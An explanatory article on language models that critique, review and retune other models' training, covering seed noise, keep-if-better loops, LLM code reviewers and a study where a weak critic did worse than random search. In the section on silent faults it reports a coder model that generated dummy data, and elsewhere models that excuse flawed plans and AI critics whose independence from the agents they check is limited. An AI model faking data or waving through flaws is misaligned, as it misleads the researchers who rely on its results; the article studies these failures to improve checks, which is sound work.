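# Language models that critique and retune other models' training: how these supervisors fail and how they are checked

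## How a language model supervises another model's training

Training a machine-learning model requires choosing how quickly it should learn, how much data to process at a time, when to stop and which of two versions to keep. Researchers used to make these choices by hand or with simple search programs, but many now leave some of them to a language model. This supervisor monitors, reviews or steers the training of another model, which may be a small language model, a classifier for tables of data or the controller of a robot arm. Its role ranges from commenting on the code to deciding which version to keep.

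The practice grew out of automated hyperparameter search, in which a program tries many settings and keeps the ones that score best. Auto-WEKA (2013) and its successors worked this way. They searched a restricted space and had a criterion of success that a machine could check, as Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues note in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026). In the mid-2020s, language-model agents took over parts of the work because they can rewrite the training code itself and write an explanation of why a run went badly.

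Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development and collaborated with people on over 90%, with none of the measured work fully autonomous (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*). The evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

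### Training runs, settings and scores

During a training run, a program called the training code runs the model on a batch of examples, measures how wrong the model's outputs are (the loss), and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers (the weights) to lower the loss. It repeats these steps many times.

Hyperparameters are the training settings that a person or a program picks before a run or changes during it, unlike the weights, which are learned in training. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. The batch size is the number of examples used for each step. Weight decay pulls the weights toward zero, which makes it harder for the model to memorize its examples. A full set of such choices is a training recipe. For instance, in *AI Training Manager*, Rao and Advani (2026) trained a six-layer language model on short stories for 10,000 steps, with a learning rate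 that fell from 0.001 to 0.0001.

Changes to a training recipe can be tiny. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) reproduces edits that an agent made to the training file of a small language model. In round 14, the agent raised one momentum setting of the optimizer (the part of the code that updates the weights) from 0.95 to 0.97 and left the learning rate at 0.0003 and the weight decay at 0.1. In round 27, it replaced two normalization layers with layers of a different type.

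A model's loss on its training examples can fall without the model learning anything general. When Rao and Advani cut their training set to 2,000 stories, the training loss fell to 0.118, while the loss on stories outside the training set fell at first and then rose to 1.971. Researchers therefore hold back two portions of the data. They use the score on the first, the validation score, to choose between candidates. The score on the second, the test score, plays no part in any choice. In *LLMZero*, Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut each of their datasets to 5,000 training, 500 validation and 500 test examples. The test portion matters because a search that tries fifty recipes and picks the one with the best validation score is selecting partly for quality and partly for a lucky fit to the 500 validation examples.

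### Seed noise

Two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds rarely give the same score, because the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. This variation is called seed noise. One way to measure it, described in *Signal and Noise* (2025), is to train several models with one configuration, average each model's score over its last few saved versions, and take the standard deviation across models. That takes too much compute for large models, so the paper proposes measuring only how much the score varies among the last saved versions within a run.

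Comparing one run of recipe A with one run of recipe B assumes that A would score the same if it were run again. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) likens running the same recipe twice to measuring one object twice, to learn how precise the ruler is, before claiming that two objects differ in length. The paper found that its team had been reporting differences too small for their measurements to distinguish.

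Random variation limits how precisely training runs can be compared, and its size depends on the run. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.0027 in validation loss for a model of 50 million parameters (weights), trained with five random seeds on 6 billion tokens, or word pieces. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports 0.0082 for a model of 300 million parameters trained on only 200 million tokens. Varying only the starting weights produced 0.0076, and varying only the data order produced 0.0072, so either source of randomness alone can cause most of the spread.

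The very short runs that suit automated loops can be much noisier. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) reports measurements from a version of autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's framework for letting an agent edit training code, on a small desktop Mac. Five minutes of training completed only 20 steps, and the standard deviation across seeds was 0.038 bits per byte, a measure of loss per byte of text. Large effects still stood out: halving the model's depth setting improved the score by about nine times that amount, and halving the batch size by about three times. A single comparison could not have reliably detected a change of 0.01. The seeds varied only the starting weights, all runs were on one machine, and the paper does not test whether longer training is less noisy.

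### The loop

Most systems with a supervisor run some version of what Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Critic Can Hurt*, describe as a propose–evaluate–correct loop:

1. A proposer, which may be a language model or a plain search algorithm, writes a code change or chooses the next settings.
2. The system trains a model accordingly and computes a validation score.
3. A critic reads the score and the record of earlier rounds and comments. Du and colleagues give the example "boosting underperforms here; try a neural family next", which is advice to switch from one type of model to another.
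4. A gate, meaning a rule or program, decides whether the change stays. Some systems also have a gate that decides whether to follow the advice.
5. The score, the comment and any crash go into a history, which shapes the next proposal.

The simplest gate is the keep-if-better rule, which accepts a change whenever its measured score beats that of the incumbent, the best candidate so far, by any margin. In *ALPHALAB*, Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a bare keep-if-better loop as a baseline for their more elaborate system. A language model proposed a change to a small language model's training recipe, trained the small model within a 20-minute limit, and kept or reverted the change according to the score. Fifty rounds produced three improvements.

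The same model can be both proposer and critic. In Du and colleagues' experiments, a single call to a language model produces both the assessment and the next configuration. Hogan and colleagues' system, AlphaLab, splits the work among several agents, which share what they learn through a written "playbook".

The search is also random, separately from the training. Hogan and colleagues repeated the experimental phase of one AlphaLab campaign until they had five results from identical inputs, and the best scores ranged from 0.964 to 1.020 bits per byte. Their bare loop had also reached 1.020. Comparing one search with a critic to one without therefore gives weak evidence about the critic, even if every candidate's score is exact.

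### Four places where a supervisor can act

A supervisor can review the code before a run. AlphaLab's critic audits the program that will score all later experiments for faults such as test data that has leaked into training. Such a fault can invalidate a whole campaign. In Hogan and colleagues' trials, one small model ran 33 experiments with a wrong conversion to bits per byte, which made every result worthless. The system caps the number of review rounds because a language model told to find problems keeps reporting them after the real ones have been fixed.

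A supervisor can also predict, before any training, which change will work. *Rehearse* (2026) tested a language-model judge on pairs of changes in which exactly one had improved the score. The judge was right on 79.5% of the pairs for which it gave a verdict. As successful changes accumulated in a project, its accuracy fell from 82.8% to 56.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but it gave verdicts just as often.

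A supervisor can suggest changes between training runs. In LLMZero, an agent reads summaries and plots of the last run's training curves, diagnoses what went wrong, and proposes new values for several settings at once. It also proposes which saved version of the model to resume from.

Advice can also take effect during a run. Rao and Advani's manager receives measurements at regular intervals and may change the learning rate, the weight decay and a few other settings. A fixed program rejects any change outside set limits but does not check whether the diagnosis behind the change is correct. LLMZero has a second agent that looks at each run every 15 minutes and may stop it. A stopped run never produces the final score that would show whether stopping it was a mistake.

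After a run, the keep-if-better rule, a stricter statistical rule or another language model can decide what the loop keeps. Such decisions can apply to findings as well as code. *Build, Don't Play* (2026) describes research agents that develop a player for the game Hearthstone Battlegrounds. They share a memory of findings, and a claim enters it only after surviving a check designed to refute it. Without that check, the agents could record a measurement that reflected noise or a data leak as a result and base later work on it.

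### One comment, followed through the loop

Suppose a team trains a small language model in such a loop. Over many seeds, its recipe would average a validation loss of 3.412, with a standard deviation of 0.008, close to what *Pre-training under infinite compute* measured. The loop runs each candidate only once, so it doesn't have that average. The incumbent's loss was 3.410. The proposer then lengthens the warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate climbs to its full value, and the next run has a loss of 3.420. The critic attributes the increase to the learning rate and recommends halving it from 0.0006 to 0.0003.

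This is reasonable-sounding advice. Learning rates that are too high do spoil training runs. But nobody could yet call it right.

The 0.010 rise that the critic noticed may not be real. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.008, or about 0.011, which is larger than the rise. Running each recipe five times, for ten training runs in total, would reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.005, and a real rise of 0.010 would then begin to be detectable.

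If the rise is real, the learning rate is only one possible cause. The proposer had just changed the warm-up, so the obvious test is to change it back. If the training loss fell while the validation loss rose, the model is probably memorizing, and more weight decay or more data may be a better remedy. In loops with a fixed time limit, the score can also change because the run completed more or fewer steps. In the measurements on the desktop Mac, halving the batch, the depth or both raised the count from 20 steps to between 38 and 133. The cause could also be an error in the code that computes the score.

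To test the critic's comment, the team would have to train with both learning rates, keeping everything else equal and using the same handful of seeds for each. Even a clear win for 0.0003 would support only this one comment, and perhaps only for runs of this length. To learn whether the critic is worth using in the search as a whole, the team would need a no-critic baseline. They would run the same search several times with the same budget but without the critic, then compare the final test scores.

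A typical loop does none of this. It trains once at a learning rate of 0.0003 and reads the score. If neither the warm-up nor the learning rate makes any difference, and the noise follows a bell curve, the new run still has an 84% chance of scoring below 3.420, because 3.420 was an unlucky draw. The critic will then appear to have been right. In about 40% of cases the run will also beat the incumbent's 3.410, and the keep-if-better rule will keep a change that brings no real gain, which is a false acceptance. The history will then record that halving the learning rate fixed a problem, and the critic reads that history before its next comment.

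### Three recurring failures

That example shows three problems that recur in real systems. Nobody tested the advice, and the critic reacted to random variation. The apparent confirmation was also not independent, because it came from the same noisy score that had prompted the comment, and the critic's own explanation went into the record.

Du and colleagues start their study from the observation that the loop tests a model's proposals but usually not its advice. A bad proposal wastes only one run, because the system trains it, sees that it scores poorly, and keeps the incumbent. In most systems nothing scores or filters the critic's comments, so a bad comment can influence every proposal that follows. It won't displace the incumbent, at least where the scores are reliable, but it can waste runs on the wrong part of the search space while better candidates go untried. Du and colleagues found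 that a search with a weak critic did worse than random search on seven of eight datasets.

Running the next proposal does not show whether the critic's comment was correct, because the score measures only the proposal. A proposal can succeed for reasons unrelated to the comment, or fail because the proposer carried out good advice badly. Du and colleagues therefore judge a critic by its effect on the whole search rather than by the correctness of single comments.

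A critic can react to noise even when its reasoning is sound. The critic in the example could have known everything about learning rates and still gone wrong, because it relied on a single number without checking it. Repeating runs addresses this directly, but repeats use the same budget as new ideas, and a loop that scores progress by the number of ideas tried provides little incentive for them.

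Independence is harder to judge from the outside. A check is independent to the extent that an error in the work would not also produce an error in the check. Scoring code fails this standard if the agent being scored wrote it, and so does a validation score if a search used it to choose the result being reported. AlphaLab's critic is partly independent. It starts without the context of the agent whose code it reviews, which removes one way of inheriting a mistake, but every agent in a campaign runs on the same underlying model, so the critic and the agent it reviews can make the same errors. Ding and colleagues point out that self-critique, search and memory help an agent explore but do not guarantee an independent check of its claims. They cite the chemistry agent ChemCrow, whose developers reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated its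 own work.

Outsiders often cannot supply the missing check. Of the 24 runnable research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

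## Language models as reviewers of training code

A mistake in a training program wastes the least time and compute if it is caught before the program runs. A language model can read the proposed code, as AlphaLab's critic does, and list what looks wrong. How useful that list is depends on two rates. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of real faults that the reviewer reports. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes that it flags. Many studies replace the false-alarm rate with precision, the share of warnings that are correct.

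### Silent faults

Some faults in training code stop the program with an error message and need no reviewer. Others let the program run to the end and print a believable score. Nobody knows beforehand what score the correct program would have reached, so the wrong one doesn't stand out.

Suppose a language model trains on two stories at a time, one of eight words and one of two. Both rows must have the same length, so the code adds six blank positions to the shorter story (padding) and sets the loss there to zero. If the loss averages 3.0 on the ten real words, the losses add up to 30, and the right figure to report is 30 ÷ 10 = 3.0. A programmer might instead write:

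```
loss = token_losses.mean()
```

This line divides by all 16 positions and gives 1.875. The program doesn't crash, and the loss still falls during training. But heavily padded batches have less influence on the weights, and the score depends on the amount of padding. If the validation code contains the same line, a later change that pads every story to 16 positions would lower the reported loss to 0.94 without improving the model, and a keep-if-better rule would accept that change.

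A reviewer who sees only this line cannot tell that it is wrong, because it would be correct in a program without padding. To find the fault, the reviewer has to connect the line with the code that assembles the batches, which is often in another file.

*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) lists silent faults such as a layer that the model never calls, and an optimizer created before the model's last layer was replaced, which therefore never updates the new layer. Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *BuggyMLE*, planted bugs in working machine-learning projects. One bug shifted the labels by one place. The validation score stayed at 0.953 while the test score fell to 0.017, so a search that used only validation scores would not have detected the bug.

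Loops that revise code only after an error message miss faults that let the code keep running. In *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents*, Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues (2025) had a supervisor model direct a coder model through a particle-physics analysis. When the code raised an error, the supervisor revised its instructions and the coder tried again. The data-preparation stage failed in 93 of 219 trials. In 41 of those failures every data weight was zero, and in 15 the coder had generated dummy data. These faults do not necessarily raise an error. The researchers could detect them because they had reference solutions for comparison, which a team doing new work would not have.

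### CriticGPT

OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study of models as code reviewers. It describes CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 family trained to criticize code that ChatGPT had written. The researchers wanted to help the human contractors whose ratings OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, who were missing errors.

To get code with known bugs, the team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each one as if they had caught it in a code review. To make the bugs harder to find, the contractors also checked that an existing critic model missed each one in at least one of three attempts. They then compared several critiques of the same code side by side and rated whether each one caught the inserted bug, left out anything serious, or contained invented bugs or nitpicks. During the evaluation,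 they did not know who or what had written each critique. The team also used these ratings to train CriticGPT.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred the model's critique to the human one in 63% of cases.

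The models also invented far more problems than people did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. McAleese and colleagues made this tradeoff adjustable. Their system generated 28 critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest predicted rating plus a bonus for each passage it commented on. A larger bonus produced longer critiques, with more real bugs and more invented ones. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for training ChatGPT.

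Teams of people and models did better on this trade-off. Contractors started from CriticGPT's draft and deleted, edited or added comments. Their critiques were more complete than those of unaided people and contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own. They were no more complete than CriticGPT's, so people mostly helped by removing false claims, which nobody does in an automated loop.

The code in this study consisted of short answers from a chat assistant. A training project has many files, and McAleese and colleagues did not test whether their critic could find a fault that spans several of them.

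### Tests on machine-learning code

As late as August 2025, models reading machine-learning code were good at catching basic mistakes, such as having no independent test data, but poor at catching leaks of test data into training. A typical missed leak was choosing the input features before setting the test data aside.

Later results are better for some leaks. In *scicode-lint*, Samsonau (2026) had large models write 66 narrow yes-or-no questions about scientific code, which a small model with 8 billion parameters then answered for each file. One question is whether a program rescales its training and test data using a mean and standard deviation computed from both together. On hand-labeled notebooks from the data-science site Kaggle, the tool caught every preprocessing leak, and 65% of its warnings were right. It found only 18% of cases where a program reused its test data, and none where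 the training and test data overlapped.

The tool was 97.7% accurate on its own short test programs, but that is weak evidence of how well it works on real projects. When it was run on code from published papers that had not been used to tune its questions, a larger model judged 54% of its warnings correct. For the questions about training neural networks, the larger model judged 11% of the warnings correct. That 11% is imprecise because the whole sample contained only 74 warnings, and a bigger model might do better with the same questions.

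Another way to review research code is to compare it with a description of what it should do. In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) gave 22 models a paper and its code and asked for every discrepancy between the two. The 92 real cases came from complaints on GitHub and from published attempts to reproduce papers. The best two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 46.7% of these. The models did worse on long inputs and on papers they had not seen in training, so part of the 46.7% may come from familiarity with the work. The test leaves out plain bugs, and newer models may score higher.

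A model can also recognize a flaw and then excuse it. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) studied written experiment plans rather than code. The researchers took plans from published machine-learning papers and made a small edit to each that undermined the experiment, such as giving one method more tuning than its rival. Claude Opus 5 saw each pair of plans in both orders and picked the sound one both times for 77.9% of 1,858 pairs, where guessing would give 25%. When it scored each plan separately, it gave the sound one the higher score in only 68.8% of pairs, against 50% for guessing. Separate scoring is closer to a reviewer's work, because a reviewer in a loop has no clean copy to compare with. These figures probably understate the model's ability somewhat, because the researchers had removed the easiest pairs and estimated that 14% of the rest had no clear flaw.

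In their explanations, the models often named the relevant problem but accepted the flawed plan because it was more detailed, followed common practice or disclosed what it was doing. One model said it preferred a plan with a leak because the plan openly mentioned it. Reviewers of training code could be misled in the same way, since many of the bugs that Wu and colleagues planted came with a comment justifying the change. Telling two of the models that one plan contained a flaw improved their accuracy on a harder subset. That instruction isn't safe to use in a loop, where most of the changes under review may have no serious flaw.

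Wu and colleagues ran the most demanding test on actual training code, although their agents could run the code as well as read it. Each of the 22 projects came in four versions, with one bug, five, ten, or between 23 and 60. A project counted as fully repaired if it recovered at least 99% of its original test score and a judge model confirmed that every bug was gone. Claude Opus 5.5 fully repaired 95% of the projects with one bug, 32% of those with five, 14% of those with ten, and 9% of those with 23 to 60. Every model they examined bug by bug fixed silent bugs less often than bugs that lowered the validation score. The most realistic bugs, typically plausible but poor modeling choices, were the hardest to fix.

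These are repair rates, so they can't be read directly as detection rates, and because every project in the test is broken, it gives no false-alarm rate. There is little evidence on how often a current frontier model is right when it only reads training code. *scicode-lint* comes closest to measuring this, but it uses a small model.

### How many warnings are right

A benchmark usually contains a far higher share of faults than ordinary work does, so a reviewer's warnings are wrong more often in ordinary work. Suppose 5% of proposed changes contain a fault, and a reviewer detects 80% of faults and wrongly flags 10% of sound changes. Out of 1,000 changes, it flags 40 of the 50 faulty ones and 95 of the 950 sound ones, so about 30% of its 135 warnings are right.

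| Faulty changes | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 100% | 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 80% | 2% | 68% |
| 30% | 80% | 10% | 77% |

When faults are rare, catching every fault barely helps, while reducing false alarms helps a great deal. The last row shows why a reviewer can look reliable on a test set full of faults but be less reliable in use, where faults are rarer. The reviewer is more reliable here when it passes a change than when it flags one. Of the 865 changes it passes in the first row, only 10 are faulty, or about 1.2%, compared with 5% before the review.

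CriticGPT's results on real data are close to those in the first row. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, that a first rater had called flawless. Without a critique, a second rater marked down about 6% of such answers. When CriticGPT reported a problem and a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, the contractor marked it down substantially 24% of the time. That is four times the rate without a critique, but about three out of four reports still did not lead to a substantially lower rating. The contractors may also have found some critiques more persuasive than they deserved.

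All such figures depend on what counts as a fault. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had ten frontier models audit 20 general software projects and compared their reports with 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. The best run found 20.8% of those bugs, and at most 8.1% of any run's reports matched one. Counting only those fixes as bugs would make over 90% of the reports false alarms, but a panel of models confirmed 84% of a sample of the unmatched reports as real bugs, and a human grader mostly agreed with the panel. For a training loop, a useful definition would count a fault only if it changes the result or what the result means.

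Paina and colleagues also found a milder trade-off than the CriticGPT study did. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna found 17.3% of the maintainers' bugs, up from 5.3%, while the share of its reports that matched one of those bugs stayed at about 7%. However, it produced over three times as many reports for someone to check.

### Reading the code or running a test

A small test can confirm or refute many warnings without any training. For the padding fault, the test computes the loss on the two stories, adds more blank positions and computes it again. If the code is correct, the loss doesn't change. Comments in the code, however convincing, don't affect the result.

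Gwardys's library runs 18 checks of this sort on a single batch, typically in about one second. One check replaces the first example in the batch with a copy of the second and verifies that the outputs for the other examples stay the same. This check exposed a real bug in GCViT, an image model in a widely used library: the model's prediction for one picture depended on the other pictures in the batch. On 191 models from families not used to develop the tool, the checks caught 78% of the planted bugs and reported no new failures after harmless edits.

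Fixed checks catch only the errors their authors anticipated. Gwardys reviewed 28 reproduced bugs from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and 18 silent training errors from TrainCheck's collection, and judged that a tool with fixed checks could catch only three in each set. TrainCheck is a system that learns from records of correct runs which relationships should hold during training. It detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training step, but a team writing a new kind of model may have no correct runs for it to learn from.

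A training program can score well while it still contains several bugs, so a good score from a full run does not show that a particular warning was wrong. On the projects with ten bugs, Claude Opus 5.5 recovered 92% of the original test score on average but fully repaired only 14% of the projects.

A plain script may be enough when someone can state in advance what correct behavior looks like. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model looked for planted flaws in medical prediction models by querying them, without seeing their code. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, missing only the smallest of the planted reversals (flaws that made a risk factor push the prediction the wrong way). A fixed script found the flaws in all 24 models, but its design almost guaranteed that result. It used a list of established risk factors to catch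 the eight reversals.

The reviewer could write its own tests for faults that no one has listed, so that each warning comes with a program that fails if the fault is real. *WitnessGym* (2026) measured how well coding agents construct such tests for bugs planted in real software projects, and the agents struggled more as the surrounding code grew. The tests can also repeat the reviewer's misunderstanding of what the code should do.

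## A critic that did worse than random search

After a run, a critic can read the scores so far and recommend what to try next. Such advice is harder to check than a warning about code. A one-second test can show that a loss calculation mishandles padding, but no quick test can show whether a neural network is the right thing to try next. To check a critic's advice, Du and colleagues ran the same search with and without the critic and compared the results.

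### Ninety-six pipelines and four kinds of search

A pipeline in the study is a complete method for making predictions from a table of data. It combines one of eight model families, one of four sets of transformations of the input columns, and one of three hyperparameter presets, so each dataset has 8 × 4 × 3 = 96 pipelines. Before any search began, the researchers trained all 96 on each dataset and stored their validation and test scores.

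Each search lasted eight rounds. In each round it chose an untried pipeline and received that pipeline's validation score. After the last round it returned the incumbent, and the researchers looked up the incumbent's test score.

The scores are AUCs, short for "area under the curve". An AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as a customer who will cancel a contract, above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

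The study compares four kinds of search, or arms:

1. The no-critic baseline picks at random among the untried pipelines.
2. A second random search does the same with different seeds, which shows how far two searches without a critic differ by luck.
3. The real critic is a language model. It reads the names and validation scores of the pipelines tried so far and a list of the untried ones, writes an assessment, and names the next pipeline. If it names none on the list, the program picks one at random.
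4. The oracle always takes the untried pipeline with the highest stored validation score. No real critic can see those scores, so this arm marks the most that advice could achieve.

Each pipeline has one stored score, so random variation in training cannot favor one arm of the experiment, and the critic cannot mistake noise from random seeds for a trend. Any harm therefore comes from the choice of pipelines. But the model gives its assessment and makes its choice in a single call, so the experiment cannot distinguish bad comments from sensible comments followed by bad choices.

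### Seven losses on eight datasets

The main critic was Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024. On seven of the eight datasets, its searches ended with a lower average test AUC than random search. The gaps ranged from 0.009 to 0.245 and were typically about 0.03. On the eighth, a credit-risk dataset, its average was 0.006 higher. If the critic were equally likely to help or hurt on each dataset, an average effect this low would occur less than 1% of the time.

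The critic trailed random search by the most on Adult, a set of census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Random search reached an AUC of about 0.93, while the critic's search reached 0.68. Each search returns the pipeline with the best validation score out of the eight it tries, so none of the critic's pipelines can have come close to 0.93.

Random search was hard to beat on these datasets because good pipelines were easy to find. Eight random picks out of 96 have a 91% chance of including at least one from the best quarter. The oracle beat random search by only 0.001 to 0.008 AUC. A program that improved the incumbent step by step, standing in for a critic that gives good advice, gained at most about 0.005. A critic could therefore do only slightly better than random search here, but it could do much worse. It would have more room to improve on random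 search in a pool where good pipelines are rare.

The size of the loss on Adult is uncertain. The critic always produced its most likely answer, so repeats with different seeds may have followed similar paths. The same model lost 0.278 on Adult in another set of runs, but only 0.0002 in an earlier set with ten rounds and five seeds. Du and colleagues report that results across datasets were still negative overall when they let the model's answers vary and added seeds, but that the largest losses came from the runs where its answers did not vary.

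Badly formatted answers do not explain the harm. On the Adult dataset, all 64 of the critic's answers named a valid pipeline. On the credit-risk dataset, 18 of 64 did not, and the random picks that replaced them may have limited the harm.

One recorded search on the Adult dataset shows how a critic can waste rounds. Its first pick used LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, and scored 0.930, matching the best available pipeline. In every later round the critic repeated that LightGBM had performed strongly, yet its picks scored 0.927, 0.926, 0.922, 0.928, 0.902, 0.880 and 0.651. The search lost nothing because it kept its first pipeline, but a search with a poor first pick would have needed those seven rounds to find a better one.

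A loop that continued from the latest pipeline instead of the best one would have ended at 0.651. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a related failure in a system that rewrites its own prompts for detecting symptoms in clinical text. A "guiding agent" monitored the process and corrected it when it became too cautious. The corrections overshot, and the system swung more and more widely between detecting too much and too little. Selecting the best iteration after the process finished prevented the collapse.

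### Larger models and longer searches

Du and colleagues tested six more critics on six of the datasets, or four for the smallest model. The table counts every negative average, including a few that round to zero.

| Critic | Datasets below the no-critic baseline | Largest loss in AUC | Change on Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B (2025) | 3 of 4 | 0.210 | −0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 5 of 6 | 0.245 | −0.245 |
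| Ministral 8B (2025) | 4 of 6 | 0.012 | +0.001 |
| Ministral 14B | 3 of 6 | 0.012 | +0.001 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 6 | 0.007 | +0.001 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 of 6 | 0.031 | −0.011 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 of 6 | 0.001 | +0.002 |

The very large losses disappear above 8 billion parameters, but size alone does not make a critic safe. The 70B model had negative results on five of six datasets and did worse than a newer model about a ninth of its size.

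Most of the small differences in the table can't be meaningfully interpreted. On an electricity-price dataset, the no-critic baseline averaged 0.9411 in one set of runs and 0.9465 over 30 seeds in another, a gap of 0.005 between two versions of the same random search. The 70B model's two biggest losses, 0.031 and 0.023, are much larger than that gap.

The researchers chose these six datasets partly because of how the Llama 8B critic had done on them, a choice that tends to make the other models look better by comparison. All seven critics are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the table cannot show how a current frontier model would do.

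The harm from the 8B critic nearly vanished in a bigger search, with 250 pipelines and 20 rounds. The change went from −0.245 to +0.0003 on Adult, from −0.072 to +0.0003 on the electricity data, and from −0.080 to −0.004 on a dataset of software defects. The pool and the number of rounds grew together, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The extra rounds are the likelier cause, because in a separate test with 16 rounds throughout, a critic that the researchers had programmed to give bad advice did more harm with 250 pipelines than with 96 on all five datasets.

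### Random errors and directional errors

To find out which mistakes cause the damage, Du and colleagues deliberately corrupted the program that gives good advice. In each round, a faulty choice replaced the good one with probability p. They used three kinds of fault: a random untried pipeline, the worst untried pipeline, and the worst pipeline that differs from the incumbent in just one component. Deliberately choosing a bad pipeline imitates a directional error, which repeatedly steers the search the wrong way.

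Random faults lowered AUC by at most 0.005, even when they replaced every choice. The good advice had added about that much, so the search did about as well as random search. Choosing the worst untried pipeline every time lowered AUC by 0.019 to 0.093, depending on the dataset. But the loss exceeded 0.01 only once these errors made up 60% to 90% of the choices on eight datasets, and 100% on the ninth.

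Both results occur because the loop keeps the best pipeline found so far, so a bad pick wastes only one round. A critic that makes random errors still explores the pool as widely as the no-critic baseline, but one that keeps returning to a weak family of models uses up its rounds there and leaves good pipelines elsewhere untried.

The losses in this experiment can't be applied directly to the real critic. On Adult, always choosing the worst untried pipeline lost 0.084, far less than the 0.245 that the 8B critic lost. No eight pipelines can have a lower best validation score than the eight worst, so the two experiments must have differed in something besides the advice, perhaps in how the searches started.

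### Effective rounds

A simple model shows when a critic's good rounds can make up for the ones it wastes. Suppose a search has T rounds, and each round with a critic is one of three types:

- With probability q the critic is competent, and its pick is as good as the best of m random picks.
- With probability β a directional error wastes the round, and the incumbent cannot improve.
- With the remaining probability, 1 − q − β, the pick is an ordinary random one.

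A competent round is worth m random picks, a wasted round is worth none, and an ordinary round is worth one. The average round is therefore worth

qm + (1 − q − β) = 1 + q(m − 1) − β

random picks. Multiplying by T gives the number of effective rounds, T(1 + q(m − 1) − β). Random search has exactly T of them, so the critic's search has more only if q(m − 1) > β.

With T = 8, q = 0.3, m = 3 and β = 0.3, the critic is competent in 30% of rounds and wastes another 30%. The search then has 8 × (1 + 0.6 − 0.3) = 10.4 effective rounds, which suggests that this critic is worth having.

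That conclusion can be wrong. Suppose each pipeline independently scores 1 or 0 with equal probability. A random pick finds a 1 with probability 0.5. A competent round finds one unless all three of its picks score 0, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. The critic's chance per round is 0.3 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.4625, lower than a random pick's. Over eight rounds, the critic's search fails to find a 1 in 0.70% of cases, and random search fails in 0.39%.

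The formula is wrong here because it counts three picks as three times as valuable as one. When half of all pipelines are good, the second and third picks often add nothing. With these scores, the critic would break even at β = 0.225 instead of the 0.6 the formula allows. If only 1% of pipelines were good, the critic would find one with probability 0.0129 per round, compared with 0.01 for random search, which is almost the 30% advantage the formula predicts.

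In this model, the condition q(m − 1) > β is thus necessary but not sufficient for a critic to beat random search on average. The datasets in the study were probably closer to the coin-flip case, since random search came near the best possible score within eight rounds.

Du and colleagues did not measure q, m or β for any real critic. Their model treats rounds as independent, but a real critic that misjudges a family of models is likely to misjudge it again. Their evidence that real critics make directional errors is indirect. They compared how often each critic picked each family of models with how often the oracle did, on a measure where 0 means identical choices. The 8B critic scored 8.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 3.2.

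A similar argument gives the share of directional errors that a search can tolerate. Let T_sat be the number of useful rounds it needs to come close to the best available score. If errors waste a share p of the rounds, (1 − p)T useful rounds remain on average. Requiring at least T_sat of them gives

p ≤ 1 − T_sat/T.

In the study, good advice needed one to three rounds (T_sat). For T = 8 rounds, the tolerance is then between 1 − 3/8 = 0.63 and 1 − 1/8 = 0.88, close to the measured 0.6 to 0.9. With 20 rounds and the same T_sat, it would rise to between 0.85 and 0.95, which fits the finding that the harm nearly disappeared in the longer search.

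This rule holds only on average. If a search needs three useful rounds out of eight and errors waste each round independently with probability 62.5%, it will get fewer than three useful rounds 37% of the time. A team that wants a reliable result needs an error rate well below the tolerance.

### Prompting, gates and wider search

Asking the 8B critic to reason step by step reduced its loss on Adult from 0.278 to 0.041, but it still did worse than the no-critic baseline, which uses no calls, on three of four datasets. Sampling five answers per round and combining them used five times as many calls and did worse on Adult, with a loss of 0.071.

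Training the critic worked better. Du and colleagues fine-tuned the 8B model on the oracle's choices from seven datasets and tested it on the eighth, repeating this for each dataset. The trained critic never fell more than 0.003 AUC below the baseline, but it didn't clearly beat the baseline on any dataset. The method also requires knowing which untried pipeline was best, which a team can only learn by training them all.

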